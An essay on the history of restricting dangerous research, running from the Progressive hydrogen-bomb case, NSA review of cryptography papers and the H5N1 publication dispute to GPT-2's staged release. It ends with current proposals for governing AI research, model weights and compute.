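The Atomic Energy Act created a legal category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power, except what the government had declassified. Penalties under the act went as far as death. Wellerstein writes that the law was vague about information that private citizens had worked out for themselves. Many people read it as covering that information too. On this reading, a physicist with no government funding could commit a crime by publishing a weapon design they had thought of at home.

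Hardly anyone challenged the law for three decades. The students who designed atomic bombs in the 1970s all agreed to censor themselves. Then a freelance writer, Howard Morland, wrote an article on how the hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

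The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the ideas in the public literature. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, testified for the government that the literature did not reveal them. The judge, Robert Warren, sided with Bethe. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article without a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches. He banned publication on 26 March, mainly because a court could later reverse a mistaken ban but nobody could reverse a nuclear war, a difference he called the "disparity of risk".

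Over the next three months the magazine's case grew stronger. It turned out that officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and that the library at Los Alamos had kept them on its public shelves for several years. The government admitted that one of them revealed all three concepts that it called the essential secret of the bomb. Newspapers and magazines, including the *Milwaukee Sentinel* in its coverage of the case, also published guesses about the design. Warren still refused to lift the ban. In a second order under the same title (Warren, June 1979), he ruled that a mistaken declassification does not put a document in the public domain, and that the press articles were too vague and speculative to count.

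Warren had a point about the guesses, since a correct statement is more useful to a reader who knows it is correct than to one who finds it among a dozen wrong ones. But the lawsuit itself publicly confirmed that Morland was right and encouraged other people to work out what he had written. Google's announcement about its quantum circuits later had a similar effect.

In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case. The magazine's editor told The Harvard Crimson that the case had cost $150,000 in legal fees so far. The appeal judges had seemed sceptical of the government, but they never ruled, so the case did not settle whether the government may suppress a secret that a citizen has worked out alone.

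Warren had predicted direct and immediate damage to the United States. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, but nobody has shown that the article helped either of them. Governments hide their sources, so this is only weak evidence that the ban was unnecessary, but it fits Warren's observation that acquiring the industrial capacity was a bigger obstacle than acquiring the information.

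### The NSA and the cryptographers

The NSA had a more difficult problem, because a reader can use a new cipher without an industrial base. As academics began to study cryptography in the 1970s, the agency feared that their work would give foreign governments codes the NSA could not break, or alert those governments to weaknesses in the codes they already used. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the agency's response.

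In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers from his home address. He warned that papers at a coming symposium might break arms export law, which treated some cryptography as a munition. The agency's director later denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would defend the presenters if the government prosecuted.

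The Patent Office also issued secrecy orders. One went to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. He faced two years in prison if he disclosed its principles, and the office didn't tell him why it had issued the order, how long it would last or how to appeal. Another order covered a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle planned to sell. The office withdrew both orders in 1978 after press coverage and protests.

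That May, a Justice Department memorandum concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. But the memorandum was not binding. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that the NSA kept claiming the rules let the government require this permission.

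The NSA also had influence through research funding. It reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, and in 1980 it objected to two from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, co-inventors of RSA. It suggested that they talk to the agency about funding instead. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days during a review. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

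A study group made up of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with three members chosen by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

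Reports conflict on how well this worked. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982. The NSA saw security problems in two, and it settled both cases amicably with the authors. Pierce, writing two years later, calls the system a failure and quotes a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein's figures are evidence against this, because the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 would have been a substantial share. But MIT already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA, and a few cooperative universities could account for most of the total. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the system still in effect, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research.

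The review did little harm partly because it restricted little. The ideas that most worried the NSA, public-key cryptography and RSA, had come out before the review began. The agency's main remaining fear was that journal referees would read a "blockbuster" paper before the NSA's reviewers had finished with it.

Even this modest system would be hard to copy for AI. Wallerstein thought the system depended on a field of a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other, and on a government agency that understood their work as well as they did. The AI conference NeurIPS received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. Voluntary schemes also have a mixed record. Pierce notes that American reporters largely complied in the Second World War, when the government gave them a narrow list of military subjects to avoid, but that a voluntary 1954 scheme to keep unclassified business data from foreign countries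 was largely ineffective.

### The rule that research is either classified or open

Officials applied the arms export rules to other fields too. In August 1982 they forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that secrecy on this scale would slow American science enough to damage the country's security.

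President Reagan settled the argument in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government should classify the results of federally funded fundamental research if they need protection, and otherwise leave them unrestricted unless a statute requires restrictions. Agencies should decide whether to classify a project before they award the money.

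Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone. Another commentary from the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the text and its cover memorandum left a loophole for further control. The exception for statutes was a weakness because the export laws behind the San Diego withdrawals were statutes. In practice, the rule has lasted. In a 2008 memorandum, reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, the Defense Department told its agencies that the rule still applied.

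Recent American measures mostly restrict who takes part in open research. The National Science Foundation plans to bar its grant holders from working with foreign organizations on government risk lists, which include some Chinese universities, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, announced measures against foreign influence and theft in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. These rules may keep tacit knowledge from rivals, but rivals can still read the published papers.

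The directive has two limits that matter for AI. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work, so it protects a university paper on a new training method but doesn't affect what an AI company keeps to itself. It also offers no option between full secrecy and full openness, which becomes a problem when a project that looks harmless at the start produces a dangerous result.

### The influenza papers

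In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. The US government had helped fund the work and had not classified it.

The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not enforce this, but the journals agreed to delay publication while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

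In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting decided that a system for sharing the full details only with approved readers could not be set up quickly, and favoured publishing both bird flu papers in full after a delay. The American panel saw revised versions in March and changed its advice to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June. The Dutch government had more power than the American panel, because it could require Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper abroad. He applied under protest and received one.

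The delay gave governments time to discuss the risk, and influenza researchers paused similar experiments for about a year. But the delay came too late to keep the details secret, because Fouchier had already spoken about his results at a conference in September 2011, and editors, referees and panel members had copies of the papers.

American policy then began to cover earlier stages of research. From March 2012, agencies had to check the projects they funded for this kind of risk, and universities later had to do the same. A policy issued in May 2024 combined these rules and was due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research here means work that makes a pathogen or toxin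 more dangerous in one of several listed ways.

The replacement came more than ten months late. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) was approved on 20 July 2026 and replaces the 2024 policy. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it permanently bans federal support for such work and judges each project by its possible consequences instead of using the old list of regulated pathogens. Researchers and their institutions must declare that their proposals fall outside the ban, and a single independent board will review doubtful cases for all agencies. Agencies had 120 days to publish their guidance, and projects that the National Institutes of Health had suspended in 2025 were to stay suspended until then. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026)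 gives mid-November as the planned start and reports that experts fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Biology policy has moved from editing a finished paper to refusing to fund the experiment. This avoids the problem of 2012, since there is no result to hide. But officials now have to predict what an experiment will find, and the ban doesn't cover privately funded work. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not ban funding for biological research that uses AI, but sets up a group of officials from several agencies to monitor it.

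### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back an AI system in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. It published a paper on the model and released a small version, but withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

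Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and published their own version in August. They wanted to show that publishing only part of the work was pointless because a malicious group could easily do the same as they had. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that computer security researchers often delay publishing a flaw by only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticized OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his team published a similar model in full, he argued that such models were dangerous and that researchers needed access to them to prepare defences.

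OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights and training data, but its paper described the design. The students who reproduced the model needed only a dataset and computing power, and donated cloud credits covered the computing. The episode is often cited as proof that withholding AI research is futile, but it is evidence that withholding weights offers little protection when the method is public and training is cheap. Few groups of students could now afford to train a leading model.

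GPT-2 also turned out to be much less dangerous than some people had feared, although OpenAI could not have been sure of this in February. The staged release delayed other researchers' access to the full model by up to nine months, but it gave OpenAI time to study misuse before the release became irreversible.

### Proposals for AI research

Some researchers favour review before publication, in which a laboratory, conference or outside panel considers how people might misuse a result. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Roughly six in ten agreed that institutions in the field should carry out such reviews. The question was about review by the researchers' own institutions, so the result does not show support for government censorship. Only about one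 in six of those invited took part, and people who cared about ethics may have been more likely to answer. The survey dates from autumn 2019, during the argument about GPT-2, and opinions may have changed since.

Reviewers would struggle to identify the papers that matter, because the value of an idea like the transformer may become clear only when it is tested at large scale. The companies with enough compute to run such tests already withhold many of their methods, so a public review would mostly cover papers from elsewhere.

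The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to go much further. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require countries to keep all but small groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

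The team includes research because better algorithms would erode the limit on computing power. DeepSeek-V3 provides a convenient example. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

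Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute as the proposed limit allows. But if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a legal training run could match DeepSeek-V3 after about 13 months. After three years, a run at the limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the improvements.

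These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because many efficiency gains may be smaller at the scale the treaty allows and researchers would have less compute to find new ones. Still, the argument is sound in principle, so limits on chips make secrecy about algorithms more valuable.

Enforcing the research ban would be the hardest part. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but a few people with a small computer can test an idea without attracting attention. The draft treaty relies on methods that include interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Governments would also have to define the forbidden research, and people would learn from a precise definition which ideas look promising. Secrecy could undermine the treaty, because countries that hide their research are harder to inspect.

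Another proposal is to improve security at AI laboratories instead of restricting papers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways of stealing a model's weights and sets out five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to stop even the most capable governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* the same year that companies should be at least as worried about the theft of algorithmic secrets, which could be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster ten times bigger. Unlike restricting papers, better security requires no law against speech and doesn't interfere with academic research. But it protects only what companies have decided not to publish, and departing employees can still take ideas with them.

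### The case for openness

Advocates of open models argue that secrecy mostly keeps technology from people it isn't meant to exclude. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that closing models would not keep American technology from China, because foreign spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive. He argued that it would mainly deprive universities, start-ups and smaller countries of the technology. Meta had a commercial interest in this argument, since it did not want to depend on a rival's models, but that interest does not affect whether closed models can be stolen.

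*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, made a more careful case. It argued for measuring marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. Most studies of misuse had not measured this. The paper also listed benefits that closed models provide less well, such as letting outsiders examine and adapt a system. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency reached a similar conclusion that July and recommended monitoring open weights for risks rather than restricting them.

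These arguments support open papers even more than open weights, since a paper is further from direct misuse and more useful to other scientists. But the evidence concerned the models of 2024. We can infer little from their small marginal risk about a much more capable model, and nobody can recall weights after releasing them. Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also be misleading, because each release looks harmless compared with the one before, although together they may add a great deal of risk.

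### Rules in force in late 2026

In the United States and the European Union, no general law requires researchers to get approval before they publish an AI paper. American export rules explicitly exempt published information and the results of fundamental research. The US government can still classify research it funds, and the Patent Office can issue secrecy orders.

The rules that do apply mostly concern models, chips and security.

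| Rule | What it covers | Effect on papers |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on advanced chips, since October 2022 | Sales to China and some other countries, with limits that have changed several times | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Documentation, and cybersecurity for the most capable models | None on publication |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they secure unreleased weights | None on publication |
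| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Patent applications that might harm national security | Can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention |

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule exempted models that anyone can download. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

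More controls on open research are possible. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that a White House strategy published in August calls for "novel security solutions" to protect American research. The strategy also aims to attract foreign scientists, which would be harder if they could not publish.

### Whether control can move to computing power and weights

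The history of nuclear weapons suggests that if the ideas are public, governments should control whatever is still scarce. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and international controls have concentrated on these materials ever since. Warren thought that even the secret of the hydrogen bomb was useless without a large industry.

Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it is unusually easy to control. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, officials can count them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Ideas have none of these properties. MIT FutureTech's finding that computing power explains most of the differences between frontier models supports targeting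 it.

The comparison with uranium fails once somebody has trained a model, because a stolen weight file already contains the result of that expensive training. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in an hour and a half. A single server with eight large-memory chips can run the model.

A company can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. At one megabit a second, the same file would take about two months to copy. But a popular service has to send a lot of text to its users, so the company can't set the limit too low, and an insider with physical access may be able to get around it. The limit doesn't help with models whose weights are already published.

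Even after a model is stolen, chips limit how many copies anyone can run. A government would need a large data centre to run millions of copies for research, but a criminal who wants help with one attack may need only a single server. Controls on chips are therefore more useful against states competing at the frontier than against small groups misusing existing models.

Efficiency gains also weaken controls on compute over time. The gas centrifuge, which made uranium enrichment more efficient, is a partial precedent, though a centrifuge plant still needs special equipment and uranium. AI efficiency has improved much faster. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that better efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but also lets the developers with the most compute reach new capabilities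 first. Controlling chips can therefore preserve a lead at the frontier without stopping others from reaching the same capabilities later. If a capability is dangerous in itself, the lead is useful only for preparing defences.

Chip controls have had mixed results. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first American export rules, and put the rental cost of the final run at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. The case shows that a good team can do a lot with restricted hardware, but not that the restrictions had no effect. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

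The other scarce resources are harder to control than chips. Training data is as easy to copy as weights, and a rival can get some of its benefit through distillation. Know-how is harder to copy, but people take it with them when they change jobs, and California, where many of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

The inference from nuclear history holds for training new frontier models, which takes large, visible data centres, but not for using existing models. Governments that rely on chips to control AI also have to care about algorithms, since each improvement reduces the number of chips a rival needs. That gives them a better reason to restrict papers than they had in nuclear physics, where no published idea could remove the need for either plutonium or enriched uranium. But a censor who blocked only papers that looked dangerous would have let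 "Attention Is All You Need" through, because it presented the transformer as a better way to translate text.
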